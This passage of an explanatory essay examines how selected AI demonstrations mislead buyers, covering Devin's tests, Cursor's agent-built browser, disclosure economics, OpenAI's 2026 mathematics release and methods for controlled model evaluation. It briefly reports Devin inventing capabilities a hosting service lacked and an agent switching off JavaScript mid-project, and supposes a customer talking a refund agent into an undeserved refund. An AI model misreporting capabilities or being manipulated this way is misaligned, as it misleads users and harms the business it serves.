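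Failures also took time, on top of the subscription fee. Devin spent over a day trying to set up several applications in a way that the hosting service did not support, and it made up capabilities the service did not have. One team member worked through Devin's attempts at a feature for several hours, gave up, and wrote the feature himself in about 90 minutes.

With only twenty tasks, three successes give a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 38% for the true success rate. Answer.AI also uses some unusual programming tools of its own, which Devin handled badly. The people who set the tasks also marked them, but they weren't harsh, and counted the research task as a success even though some of the code it produced was wrong.

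*Testing Devin* (2024) describes a second independent test with similar results, in which an engineer at Liquid AI, another AI company, gave Devin ten varied tasks at a total cost of $212. Devin fully completed one, the simplest, and partly completed another. Across both tests, it fully completed 4 of 30 tasks, or 13%. This is close to Cognition's own 13.86% partly by luck, since the tasks were different and Cognition had months to improve the product. Still, a buyer who relied on Cognition's score rather than the launch videos would have had roughly the right expectation.

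Liquid AI kept its subscription. According to *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (2025), the same engineer had learned by April 2025 to break large jobs into smaller ones and to expect Devin to do 30% to 50% of a job. Devin was still useful to someone who knew which parts to give it, despite its low success rate on whole jobs.

Coding agents have improved a lot since those tests, and the strongest now often finish work that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. Cognition reported in its 2025 performance review of Devin that the share of its proposed changes that programmers accepted had doubled over the year. Acceptance is better evidence than a video, because somebody had to decide to use the code. But the increase reflects both a better agent and, probably, customers like the engineer at Liquid AI getting better at choosing what to ask of it.

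### A browser built by two thousand agents

Showcases have grown larger as agents have improved. On 14 January 2026 Cursor, which makes programming tools, announced that a team of agents had spent close to a week building a web browser, writing over a million lines of code. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote on X that the browser "kind of works". His post drew more than 6 million views, according to *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026).

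Cursor had also published the code, so outsiders could check it. Two days later, the pseudonymous programmer embedding-shapes (2026) reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* that the code would not compile, meaning a computer could not turn it into a program that runs. The programmer tried the hundred most recent saved versions and found none that compiled cleanly. Cursor had given no instructions for building the browser and had not identified a working version. Its announcement never quite claimed that the browser was usable, but a video of rendered pages gave that impression.

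Other readers examined Truell's claim that the rendering engine was built "from scratch". He had said its parts included code for reading web pages and a custom system for running JavaScript, the language behind interactive pages. A commenter called nindalf pointed out that the project's list of borrowed software included existing libraries for both jobs, two of them from Servo, a browser engine that Mozilla started.

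Wilson Lin, the engineer behind the project, answered many of these points in an interview, *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026). He said that Cursor was studying how large numbers of agents work together and had never meant to make a usable browser. At the peak, about 2,000 agents ran at once. Requiring every saved version to compile would have slowed them all down, so Lin let them introduce small errors, which other agents usually fixed a few versions later. The agents had chosen nearly all the borrowed libraries, because his instructions didn't say how much code they had to write themselves. One agent had switched JavaScript off while others worked on it.

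Lin's account fits what embedding-shapes found. If each of thousands of versions an hour may contain a small error, something is probably broken at any given moment, and a hundred versions could represent only a few minutes' work. But this also means that when Cursor made its announcement, outsiders had no simple way to reproduce what the video showed. Cursor fixed the build and added instructions within days, and Willison then ran the browser himself. In Lin's demonstration, it loaded Wikipedia and CNN slowly but usably.

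The criticism that the browser didn't work was therefore out of date within about a week, but the objection to "from scratch" still holds. The showcase is good evidence that agents could make progress on a large project for days without human direction, which agents of Devin's generation could not do. The million lines of code are much weaker evidence. Later that month embedding-shapes also built a basic browser, by directing a single agent for three days. Willison judged the 20,000-line result a very solid basic renderer. A person steered that agent throughout, whereas nobody could steer Cursor's agents once they had started. Cursor's project is therefore better evidence of what agents do unattended, and embedding-shapes' project is better evidence of what a programmer can get from an agent.

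### Questions to put to a showcase

The furniture firm's managers could send the developer five questions about the video of the tactful reply. If the developer won't answer, the managers should assume that the model needed many tries and a good deal of help to produce the reply, though a refusal doesn't prove that the developer staged anything.

- How many tries did it take? The count should include complaints that the developer tried and dropped, and the managers should ask whether the letter is one draft or parts of several.
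- Who chose the task? A complaint that the managers pick at random from last month's mail is worth more than one the developer brings. They should also check that a polished reply to it isn't already online.
- What help did the model get? The managers need the full prompt, including any worked examples and hints, and a list of everything a person did between the complaint arriving and the letter going out. Help that the firm's own clerks could give every day is no objection.
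- What did the editor cut? Waiting time, failed steps and the cost of the run are the likeliest omissions, and an unedited recording with a visible clock would reveal the first two.
- Can an outsider repeat it? The managers should ask for the exact model version and settings, then run the same complaint themselves, followed by twenty that the developer has never seen.

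## Why developers favour demonstrations and audiences believe them

Few developers volunteer answers to questions like these, because a striking example earns them a great deal and costs little to make.

### What a striking example earns

Cursor's post about its half-working browser drew millions of views. A table showing how often the same agents failed would hardly have drawn as many. Such attention can bring in money. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a hypothetical company offering its shares to the public. Its officers present audited accounts, a forecast reviewed by its bankers, and an impressive demonstration of new technology. Outsiders have vetted the accounts and the forecast, but the company made the demonstration itself. It can also use the demonstration to open a sales meeting or persuade an engineer to join.

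A full evaluation takes more work than a demonstration and carries the risk of a result the developer would rather not publish. A developer whose model succeeds one time in twenty needs twenty attempts, on average, to get a success to film. Estimating a success rate to within 5 percentage points can take about 385 attempts, and somebody has to choose representative tasks, write a marking rule and mark every result.

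Publishing failures is even harder for a firm when its competitors don't. Suppose two developers have equally good models, each with a success rate of 80%. One publishes ten letters chosen at random, two of them bad, and the other picks ten good ones. Managers who take both sets at face value will buy from the second developer. If both published random letters, neither would be at a disadvantage, but the first to do so would lose sales until the other followed.

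### Famous informal tests become targets

People repeat some demonstrations with each new model. Simon Willison popularised one by asking models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle in SVG, a picture format written as code. Days after OpenAI released its Astra model, the blog kuber.studio described a social media feed that had filled within an hour with the same five tests, including the pelican, a ball bouncing inside a rotating box, and a copy of the game Minecraft made from a single prompt.

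The post argues that such a test stops measuring ability once it is famous, because the task never changes, a good result helps promote the launch, and the developer has weeks to prepare. Preparation can also be accidental, since the web fills up with pelicans drawn by earlier models and the next model may train on them. Asking a model to copy Minecraft has a similar weakness, because programmers have published many clones. Developers could therefore optimise for these tests, but kuber.studio gives no evidence that any did.

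A buyer can check whether a good drawing of a pelican on a bicycle reflects general drawing ability by asking for a variation, such as a heron on a tricycle. If the heron comes out much worse, the pelican was poor evidence of that ability. People still use the pelican prompt because anyone can judge the result in seconds. They can see whether the bicycle has pedals without reading a research paper.

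### Why hiding bad results should fail

Economists have a well-known argument that selective disclosure shouldn't work. If buyers know that a seller could have revealed more, they should suspect the worst, so the seller should prefer to reveal everything. Grossman (1981) explains this with boxes of apples in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*.

A box can hold up to 100 apples. Only the seller knows how many are inside, and may keep quiet but may not lie. Suppose the seller labels the box "at least six apples". A seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more, so the buyer concludes that there are exactly six. By the same reasoning, the buyer concludes that a box with no label is empty. Buyers will pay only for the worst box that fits the label, so the seller does best to state the true number.

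Economists call the round-by-round version of this argument unravelling. Suppose five developers have models with success rates of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% on the furniture firm's mail. If they all keep quiet, the managers can only assume the average, 50%, so the two best developers gain by publishing their rates. The three still silent average 30%, so the 50% developer publishes too. That leaves an average of 20%, and the 30% developer publishes. Only the 10% developer stays silent, and the managers can infer that its model is the worst.

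Grossman showed that this holds even for a monopolist who will never meet the buyer again. But it depends on several assumptions:

- The seller knows the product's quality, and buyers know that the seller knows.
- Making a statement costs nothing, and anyone can check it afterwards for free, so the seller can guarantee it.
- Buyers agree on which products are better.
- Buyers follow the reasoning all the way to the end.

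Apples fit these assumptions well. Grossman points out that a doctor's boast of being the best ulcer doctor in the world does not, because nobody can easily check it. A model's success rate on the firm's own mail falls in between. A tester can measure it but needs several hundred marked letters to do so, and the developer may not know the rate because it never ran the test. Publishing no rate is therefore weaker evidence that the rate is bad.

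Another problem with showcases is that each letter is only a noisy sign of the model's quality. Milgrom analysed that case in 1981, and Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) build on his model in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*. A seller has $N$ pieces of evidence, can show only $K$ of them, and shows the best $K$. The buyer assumes that everything hidden is no better than the worst piece shown. The buyer is not fooled, but when $N$ is far larger than $K$, the buyer learns almost nothing from the display, as with the letter picked from fifty tries.

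### Too much trust in silence and in selected evidence

Real buyers are less sceptical of silence than these theories assume. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the apple-box argument in a laboratory. One player, the sender, saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and either showed it to a second player, the receiver, or kept quiet. The receiver tried to guess the number, but the sender earned more when the guess was higher. Senders showed the high numbers and withheld the low ones. Without repeated feedback, many receivers guessed too high when the sender kept quiet. Senders had expected this, and their expectations were accurate on average.

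Another experiment, *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, let senders reveal two attributes instead of one. Senders expected that revealing only one would make receivers suspicious about the other, but receivers did not become more sceptical. Similarly, viewers of a launch video that shows a model's accuracy but leaves out its speed may not become suspicious about the speed.

The game in Farina and colleagues' experiment is closer to a showcase. A computer picked a red or a yellow urn with equal probability. Each urn held balls marked A, B, C or D, and 45% of the balls in the red urn were marked A, compared with only 10% in the yellow one. The sender saw the urn's colour and some balls drawn from it, then chose which of those balls to show the receiver, with a maximum of one in half the treatments and three in the other half. The receiver stated how likely the urn was to be red, and the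 sender earned more for a higher answer. The 414 students who took part knew how many balls the sender could choose from.

If the sender has only one ball and it is an A, there is an 82% chance that the urn is red. A sender with fifty balls almost certainly has an A to show, so if every sender showed their best ball, the right answer would be about 50%. Some did not, which raised the right answer to about 55%, according to the paper's regression estimates. The receivers' average answer fell from 82% when the sender had one ball to 64% when the sender had fifty. They understood that the evidence was selected but made only about two-thirds of the necessary correction.

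Senders with only one ball hid it about a third of the time, but those who could choose one from ten or fifty always showed one. Receivers misjudged hidden and selected evidence by similar amounts, but selection caused more error overall because it was far more common.

Senders in the experiment also earned less when they avoided misleading evidence. When senders could show three balls out of ten, 9% of them avoided it, often by showing their worst balls when the urn was yellow. They earned 32 points on average, while senders who showed their best balls earned 60. With fifty balls to choose from, the averages were 51 and 65. A developer that publishes its failures when others don't can expect the same kind of loss.

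In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) studied why people correct too little. Participants estimated the average of six numbers, each drawn at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computer then showed them every remaining number on the same side of 100 as their guess, adding others if there were fewer than three. Participants had to pass a test on these rules before they started.

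In one round the first number was 150. Participants who guessed high then saw 110, 150 and 110, while two numbers stayed hidden. Both hidden numbers had to be below 100, so the best guess for each was 70. Averaging all six numbers gives the correct estimate of 110, while averaging only the four visible ones gives 130. A control group that saw two 70s in place of the hidden numbers gave an average estimate of 109.8. The main group's average was 119.4, almost exactly halfway between 110 and 130.

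Few people made half the correction. Among participants whose answers followed a stable rule, 87% either corrected fully or ignored the hidden numbers altogether. Ignoring them is an example of selection neglect, which means treating selected evidence as a fair sample. Feedback on six earlier tasks didn't reduce this neglect, and harder arithmetic increased it. An on-screen reminder about the unseen numbers cut it by about half, which suggests that many participants could make the correction but hadn't thought of it. The furniture firm's managers could remind themselves in a similar way by writing "out of how many?" next to every example a developer shows them.

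Participants in both experiments knew how the computer or the sender had selected the evidence. People watching a launch video usually don't know how the developer chose the examples, so they may well correct for the selection even less. Professional buyers with their own money at stake might correct for it more than laboratory volunteers do.

### From one good answer to other tasks

Even an example that nobody selected can mislead people who infer too much from it. Inferring one skill from another often fails with language models, but observers are used to doing it because it works with humans. Someone who can solve college physics problems, for instance, can almost certainly do fractions.

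Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of people generalising from a model's answer to one question to its likely performance on another. Each participant estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 benchmark tasks, in subjects ranging from law to arithmetic. The researchers trained a small language model to predict people's revisions. It predicted a change more often after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%), which gives developers another reason not to show failures.

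The researchers then compared people's predicted expectations with the actual answers of eight models. GPT-4, the strongest of the eight, matched expectations best when wrong answers and missed opportunities mattered equally, scoring 0.569 out of 1. For a cautious user, who relies on a model only when at least 99% sure of it, GPT-4 came last with 0.379. People who saw it do well trusted it too much. The reversal is small, however, because the best score in the cautious case, from the much weaker Alpaca, was only 0.392.

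Vafa and colleagues also show how a more capable model can do worse in practice. In their example, one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user who recognises the first model's limits gives it only arithmetic, and all its answers are right. But after seeing the second model handle multivariable calculus, the user may trust it with all three subjects. If the three come up equally often, a third of its answers will be wrong.

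All eight models are now obsolete. Current ones make fewer such errors, but even the best still made mistakes on close variants of easy questions in *Humanity's First Exam*. The furniture firm's managers shouldn't assume that a model that calms an angry customer can also calculate a partial refund.

### First impressions outlast use

In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) found that trying a product only partly corrected a misleading pitch. They gave each of 162 people one of six GPT or Claude models, the oldest GPT-3.5 and the newest GPT-5. Beforehand, each person read a landing page with a model's name, release year and capability scores. A third of the participants saw an accurate page, a third a page for a stronger model, and a third a page for a weaker one. Participants then worked with their assigned model to recreate an image, write a message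 applying for a sales job, and invent funny acronyms.

Before the tasks, participants with an oversold model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, and those with an undersold model rated it at 4.79. Using the models narrowed this gap but did not close it, even though the oversold group had weaker models on average. The study's best models could not be oversold because there was no better model to name on the page.

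The quality of the finished work depended on the model's actual capability. Each step up in capability raised marks by 0.44 standard deviations, while each step up in the pitch raised them by 0.14, which was not statistically significant. This is stronger evidence against a large effect of the pitch than against a small one, because a study of this size could miss a modest effect and the marking was noisy. GPT-5 did the marking, and its scores correlated with human raters' at only about 0.3, roughly as well as the raters' scores correlated with one another.

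Participants' performance on the tasks also failed to predict how their opinion of the model changed. Whether the model had met their expectations was a much better predictor. Overselling therefore has a drawback, since the oversold group lowered its ratings with use while the undersold group raised them. But the oversold group still finished with the higher opinion, at least after a single session. The furniture firm therefore has good reason to hide the models' names from the staff who mark the drafts.

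### What the law can reach

Grossman distinguished laws against lying from laws that make sellers disclose particular facts. American regulators have used the first kind against several AI companies. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, brought a case against DoNotPay over a service the company promoted as "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer, and the company agreed to pay $193,000. In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing found it only 53% accurate on general text, barely better than chance.

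Both companies had made general claims about performance, which a regulator can compare with test results. A video of one excellent letter contains no such claim. The letter is real, and the developer can reply that it never promised others would be as good. To show deception, a regulator would have to argue that viewers took the letter as typical, then establish how typical it was. Establishing that probably requires the developer's records of failed attempts.

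The US Federal Trade Commission can treat true but selected examples as deceptive if they leave out something important enough to mislead. Under its guidance on customer testimonials, an advertiser who features an exceptional result should also disclose what customers can generally expect. If regulators applied the same principle to AI demonstrations, developers would have to publish a success rate beside the video.

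Farina and colleagues doubt that anyone could enforce a direct ban on selection, because selection is hard to detect. Requiring developers to publish a fixed number of examples wouldn't help much either. In the urn experiment, senders who had fifty balls and could show up to three filled nearly every place without being required to, mostly with their best balls. An effective rule would have to take the choice of examples away from developers, for instance by letting an outsider pick the tasks and requiring developers to publish every attempt.

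## What a demonstration does prove, and how chosen failures mislead

Selection weakens a demonstration as evidence of how often a model succeeds, but not as evidence that it can succeed at all. If one draft in fifty is a tactful, accurate reply, and nobody edited it or gave the model the answer, then the model can write such a reply, even though the other 49 drafts are bad.

### What one success proves and one failure doesn't

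In 2020, people posted questions that GPT-3 had answered badly, and the writer Gwern Branwen often got good answers to them by rewording the prompt or adding examples. He concluded in an essay on the model's fiction that sampling "can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence". A success is stronger evidence of what a model can do than a failure is of what it can't, because a failure may come from a clumsy prompt, a bad setting or an unlucky sample.

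Luck can still explain some successes. Ten random guesses at a question with four options include at least one right answer 94% of the time, so one right answer in ten tries doesn't prove ability. But a model would not write a 200-token letter with the right order number and refund by chance.

One genuine success is enough to disprove a claim that no language model can do something. It also shows a buyer which tasks are worth testing. It does not show how often the model succeeds, what the attempts cost, or whether the ability extends to other tasks.

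### When the best of many tries is the right measure

Some users can throw failures away at almost no cost. If an attempt costs $a$, checking it costs $b$, and each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the average cost of a success is

$$\frac{a+b}{p}$$

Suppose the furniture firm's accountant wants a formula that reproduces last year's invoice totals. A computer can test each candidate in a second. If each attempt costs one cent and one in twenty works, a working formula costs about 20 cents, and pass@k is the right measure. If the model's replies to complaints also succeed 5% of the time, a clerk who spends two minutes checking each draft will take about 40 minutes to find a good letter, but could write one in ten.

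The check also has to be accurate, especially when successes are rare. If a checker passes 1% of bad answers, about 16% of the answers it accepts are bad when the success rate is 5%, and 91% are bad when the success rate is 0.1%.

One success in many attempts also matters when that success would do harm. Suppose a dishonest customer can talk the firm's agent into an undeserved refund once in 500 attempts. That rate would look excellent in an ordinary test, but over 1,000 attempts the chance of at least one such refund is 86%. A tester who can't find this weakness has Gwern's problem, because 300 failed attempts to get such a refund rule out only success rates above about 1%, and a cleverer trick might work more often.

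### The mathematics release of October 2026

Selecting the best of many attempts works well in mathematics, because a reader can check a proof without trusting whoever produced it. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 open problems. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the company said it had given the model about 4,000 problems, so about 9% of them led to a published result.

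Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The selection was therefore mainly among problems rather than among repeated attempts at the same problem.

With the denominator, a mathematician who has a similar problem can estimate the chance of getting something publishable at roughly one in eleven. The chance of a full solution is lower. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved, which is about 6% of the 4,000.

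Counting the failures also raises the cost per result. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, and Leech and his co-authors very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000. Those figures cover only the attempts that worked. If the failures took as long, each result required about 32 hours and cost roughly $1,100 to $11,000, which is still very little for an open problem.

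OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems, so the forecast may not hold for problems chosen by someone else. Leech and colleagues contrast the 9% with the 45% rate in an earlier OpenAI announcement. Both could be accurate if the earlier problems were easier or the company counted success differently.

If people aren't told how many problems a model attempted, they will guess. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported that finding ten solutions cost roughly $2,000 in total. A month later, on a social network for mathematicians, theHigherGeometer (2026) repeated a rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems to get them, which would mean a success rate of about 2%. If the rumour was right and each failure cost as much as each success, the whole search cost about $100,000.

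None of this affects whether the theorems are true, because a proof is equally good whether it came from the first attempt or the four-thousandth. Outsiders can't rerun the model, and *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. But anyone with the training can check the proofs, unlike the letter in the launch video.

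Computers can do much of the checking. About 45% of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify each step of a proof. The post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the mathematics blog Xena, explains what a reader has to establish before relying on such code.

First, the theorem in the code must match the theorem in the paper. Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but the two-line version in the post uses Lean's natural numbers, which include zero. Since $0^3+0^3=0^3$, that version is false. Lean would accept the statement but reject any proof of it. In the OpenAI release, 290 theorems had code, and for about 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main result. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary, and OpenAI had not claimed that it covered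 more.

Second, the code has to run, and checking a proof this way can take a lot of computing power. When Anthropic produced 13 million lines of Lean proving Fermat's Last Theorem, the blog's author ran out of memory trying to compile them and had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores. Epoch AI reports that the 18-page solution of Erdős's unit distance problem grew to 1.2 million lines in Lean.

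OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three had Lean code. Another 14 needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level.

Three out of 722 is 0.4%, but that includes only what people found in a day, so the actual error rate may be higher. Errors can also spread from one paper to another. For instance, the release's paper on Hilbert's tenth problem for the rational numbers relies on two other new papers in the same collection.

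The theorems are very strong evidence of mathematical ability but weak evidence of anything else, so the furniture firm still has to test whether the model can work out a partial refund. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical uses for the theorems, though he expected mathematicians who understood the new ideas to find some.

### How critics select failures

Critics can choose their examples too, and the same arithmetic applies to failures. Suppose a good model answers 1% of questions badly and a poor model answers 20% badly. A single random question is 20 times as likely to get a bad answer from the poor model as from the good one. But a critic who asks 300 questions has a 95% chance of getting at least one bad answer from the good model and is virtually certain to get one from the poor model. If the critic shows only the worst answer, that answer is just 1.05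 times as likely to be bad with the poor model as with the good one.

When a model is popular, people come across its failures without searching for them. If 100 million people each ask it one question in a day, and it gives an absurd answer once in 100,000 times, 1,000 people will have an absurd answer they can post.

Reported failures also go out of date. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022), Samuel Bowman, then at New York University, argued that language researchers had reacted to hype by making misleading claims about what their best systems couldn't do. One of his examples involved a sound experiment from 2017, in which Robin Jia and Percy Liang added a distracting sentence to each passage in a reading test and the average score of sixteen models fell from 75% to 36%. Years later, researchers were still citing this as a weakness of current systems, although newer models handled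 the distractions much better.

Bowman worried that such claims would damage the credibility researchers needed to warn about real harms, such as biased software for screening job applicants. He also thought the claims would leave people unprepared for more capable systems, a worry that now looks justified.

Mathematics is the clearest case of later models succeeding where earlier ones were mocked for failing. Leech and colleagues recall that around 2021 all AI systems struggled with simple school word problems. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* (2026), remembers people gloating about it. According to Scientific American, until 2025 AI systems also failed "spectacularly" at the long written proofs that the International Mathematical Olympiad requires of school students. That July, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached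 the gold-medal standard, and the 722 manuscripts followed fifteen months later.

The web page of SimpleBench, a test of everyday reasoning and trick questions, shows the same process on a small scale. Its makers reported that people without specialist knowledge averaged 83.7% and beat every model, though only nine people were tested. They have since crossed out the claim and the words "Still Surpasses" in the page's subtitle.

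Most old failures were real, and a critic can cite them fairly by giving the model and the date. They mislead when a reader thinks a 2023 screenshot describes a model sold in 2026.

### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* is a benchmark based on widely shared social-media posts about elementary mistakes by models. Kelly and colleagues at Google sorted the mistakes by the skill involved and wrote new questions for each skill. One question is how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them.

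Each starting question had to be easy to explain and easy for people to answer, and a wrong answer had to look absurd. The team ran each candidate question four times on each of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and kept only the questions that any model got wrong at least once.

Adversarial selection means choosing test questions because models fail them, and it can lower a score substantially. Suppose a model answers 95% of easy questions correctly every time and gets the other 5% wrong on one try in five. Overall, it is right 99% of the time. A tester who keeps only the questions the model got wrong at least once in four tries discards the whole first group. When retested on the remaining questions, the model scores 80%, so its error rate has risen from 1% to 20% even though the model hasn't changed.

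The effect is probably milder for the leading models in *Humanity's First Exam*, because questions also got into the test when weaker models answered them wrongly. Even so, the best five models must fail less often on ordinary easy questions than their scores suggest. They scored 96% to 98% on one try, and averaged 86% when they had to be right every time.

The drop from about 97% to 86% also needs careful reading, because a model passes a family of four variants only if it answers each one correctly four times, or 16 correct answers in total. If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, only 61% of families would pass. The actual figure is much higher because the mistakes were concentrated in certain families, and 73% of wrong answers involved visual perception. But the filter also over-represents questions that a model answers inconsistently, so it exaggerates inconsistency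 as well as error.

The test does show that the best models of late 2026 still make mistakes that hardly any adult would make. It also helps compare models, since they all answer the same questions, although the five used for the filtering are at some disadvantage. The gap between the share of families a model solved with retries and the share it solved every time ranged from 7.6 percentage points for the most consistent model to 80.1 for the least consistent, a difference that would matter to buyers choosing between those two.

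*Humanity's Last Exam*, a much harder test of specialist knowledge, used a stricter filter. It removed any question that a model answered correctly during development, according to Neuroscience News. Scores at launch were therefore very low by design, and no model in the original January 2025 paper reached 10%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools.

Google launched *Humanity's First Exam* with a three-week public contest offering $50,000 in prizes for tasks that leading models still fail, as Rojas (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. The contest is a sensible way to find weaknesses for developers to fix. But a winning task doesn't show how often models fail, because someone who tried 500 tasks to find it would submit the same thing as someone who tried five.

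### The rule for a single example

A genuine success proves that a model can do a task, and a genuine failure proves that it doesn't always get the task right. To conclude more from either, a reader needs to know the total number of attempts. For a failure, the reader also needs the exact model, the date and the prompt, since a newer version or a clearer request may succeed.

If a clerk at the furniture firm finds a screenshot of a model refunding the wrong customer, the managers should run the same request twenty times on the version they would buy. If the mistake comes back, they have found a real weakness, but they still don't know how many of their 2,000 monthly customer complaints would trigger it. They can find that out only by testing the model on complaints that nobody picked for being easy or hard. They should check problems that early testers report with a new model, such as GPT-6.2,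 in the same way.

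## Running a controlled test and checking published scores

The furniture firm's managers can measure success rates themselves by testing two new candidate models on old complaints. Before they see any drafts, they should settle every choice that could favour one model.

### The steps in order

1. Define the population of tasks. For the firm, this is every complaint from the past year, including those that arrived as photographs or in another language. Leaving out a type of complaint changes the question. Dropping the injury letters, for instance, would flatter a model that handles only those badly.
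2. Draw tasks from that population at random, using a computer. Staff who choose from memory tend to choose unusual complaints. A random 200 will include only about 20 injury letters, which could measure success on them only to within about 20 percentage points either way. A firm that needs a better answer can draw extra injury letters, then give them their proper 10% weight in the overall score.
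3. Write down the prompt, the tools, the time and money allowed for each reply, and the marking rule. The managers can try out different prompts and rules first, but only on other complaints. An untried rule can penalise one model more than another. In April 2025 the testing company Artificial Analysis began accepting multiple-choice answers worded "The best answer is A". That raised the score of Meta's Scout model from 36 to 43 on the company's index, but its sibling Maverick gained only one point, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).
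4. Run each task several times. A single run can't distinguish a complaint that a model always handles badly from one where it was unlucky.
5. Mark the drafts blind. Somebody should remove the models' names and shuffle the drafts, since people who have heard that a model is good go on rating it more highly. Two people should mark some of the same letters, to show how often they disagree.
6. Include a baseline. Clerks should answer some of the same complaints, and so should any older model the firm already uses. A 70% success rate is disappointing if the clerks manage 95% and impressive if they manage 65%. The clerks need their usual time and information, or the comparison will flatter the models.
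7. Report every result, including refusals, crashes and replies that ran out of time. If a model handles 140 of 200 complaints well and times out on 20, its success rate is 70%. A tester who drops the timeouts gets 78%.

### Is 70% really better than 64%?

Suppose Model A writes an acceptable reply to 140 of the 200 complaints (70%) and Model B to 128 (64%), with one run each to keep the arithmetic simple. A different random 200 complaints would have given different scores. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) adapts standard statistics to this problem by treating a test's tasks as a random sample from a much larger set of possible tasks.

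The standard error measures how much a score typically varies from one sample to another. For a success rate $p$ on $n$ tasks, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

That gives 3.2 points for Model A and 3.4 for Model B. If the scores came from two separate samples of complaints, the standard error of the difference would be $\sqrt{3.2^2+3.4^2}$, or about 4.7 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, so the interval for the 6-point difference would run from about −3 to +15.

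But both models answered the same complaints, and the managers can compare them one complaint at a time:

| | B acceptable | B not acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| A acceptable | 112 | 28 |
| A not acceptable | 16 | 44 |

The models scored the same on 156 complaints, so only the other 44 help to separate them. Miller's method subtracts B's score from A's on every complaint, which gives +1 for 28 complaints, −1 for 16 and 0 for the rest. The average is 0.06, as before. The variance of these differences is about 0.2175, so the standard error is $\sqrt{0.2175/200}$, or 3.3 points, and the interval runs from about −0.5 to +12.5 points.

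Pairing helps because complaints that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, and that shared difficulty cancels out when the tester subtracts. If $r$ is the correlation between the two models' scores on individual tasks, then

$$SE_{A-B}=\sqrt{SE_A^2+SE_B^2-2r\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

In this example $r$ is about 0.5. A reader who knows each model's standard error and the correlation can work out the paired interval without the individual results. Miller asks developers to publish all three.

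The interval still includes zero, so the test has not established at the usual 95% standard that A is better. This doesn't mean the models are equally good. Managers with no earlier reason to prefer either model could put the chance that A is better at about 97%. They should choose A if the two models cost the same. If A costs much more, or switching to it would be disruptive, they should collect more evidence first.

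Miller's formula for the number of tasks needed is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,s^2}{\delta^2}$$

where $s^2$ is the variance of the paired differences and $\delta$ is the gap the tester wants to detect. The 1.96 comes from the 95% standard, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of meeting it when the gap is real. With $s^2=0.2175$ and $\delta=0.06$, the answer is about 475, so the managers should plan for roughly 480 complaints. With 200, their chance of detecting a true 6-point gap was only about 44%. Without pairing, they would need about 960.

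Marking one reply from each model to 480 complaints takes 32 hours at two minutes per reply. Smaller gaps take far more work to detect, because halving the gap quadruples the number of tasks needed. Detecting a 3-point gap between these models would take about 1,900 complaints. Miller's example, which assumes less random variation, needs 969 questions for the same gap, and he suggests that new benchmarks contain at least 1,000.

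Repeated runs can replace some of those tasks. In one of Miller's examples, a test of 198 questions can reliably detect a gap of 13.2 points when each model answers once, and 7.5 points when each answers ten times. Unlimited repeats would lower that only to about 6.6 points, because the test would still have just 198 questions. The tester should average the repeats for each question first, because treating ten answers to one question as ten separate tasks would make the result look more precise than it is.

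Related tasks cause the same problem. MGSM, a school mathematics test, has 2,500 questions, but they are translations of only 250 problems. A model that fails a problem in French will probably fail it in German too. When Miller allowed for this using results from Anthropic's models, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the same correction tripled it. If one faulty batch of tables produced forty of the furniture firm's complaints, the managers should treat those forty as a group.

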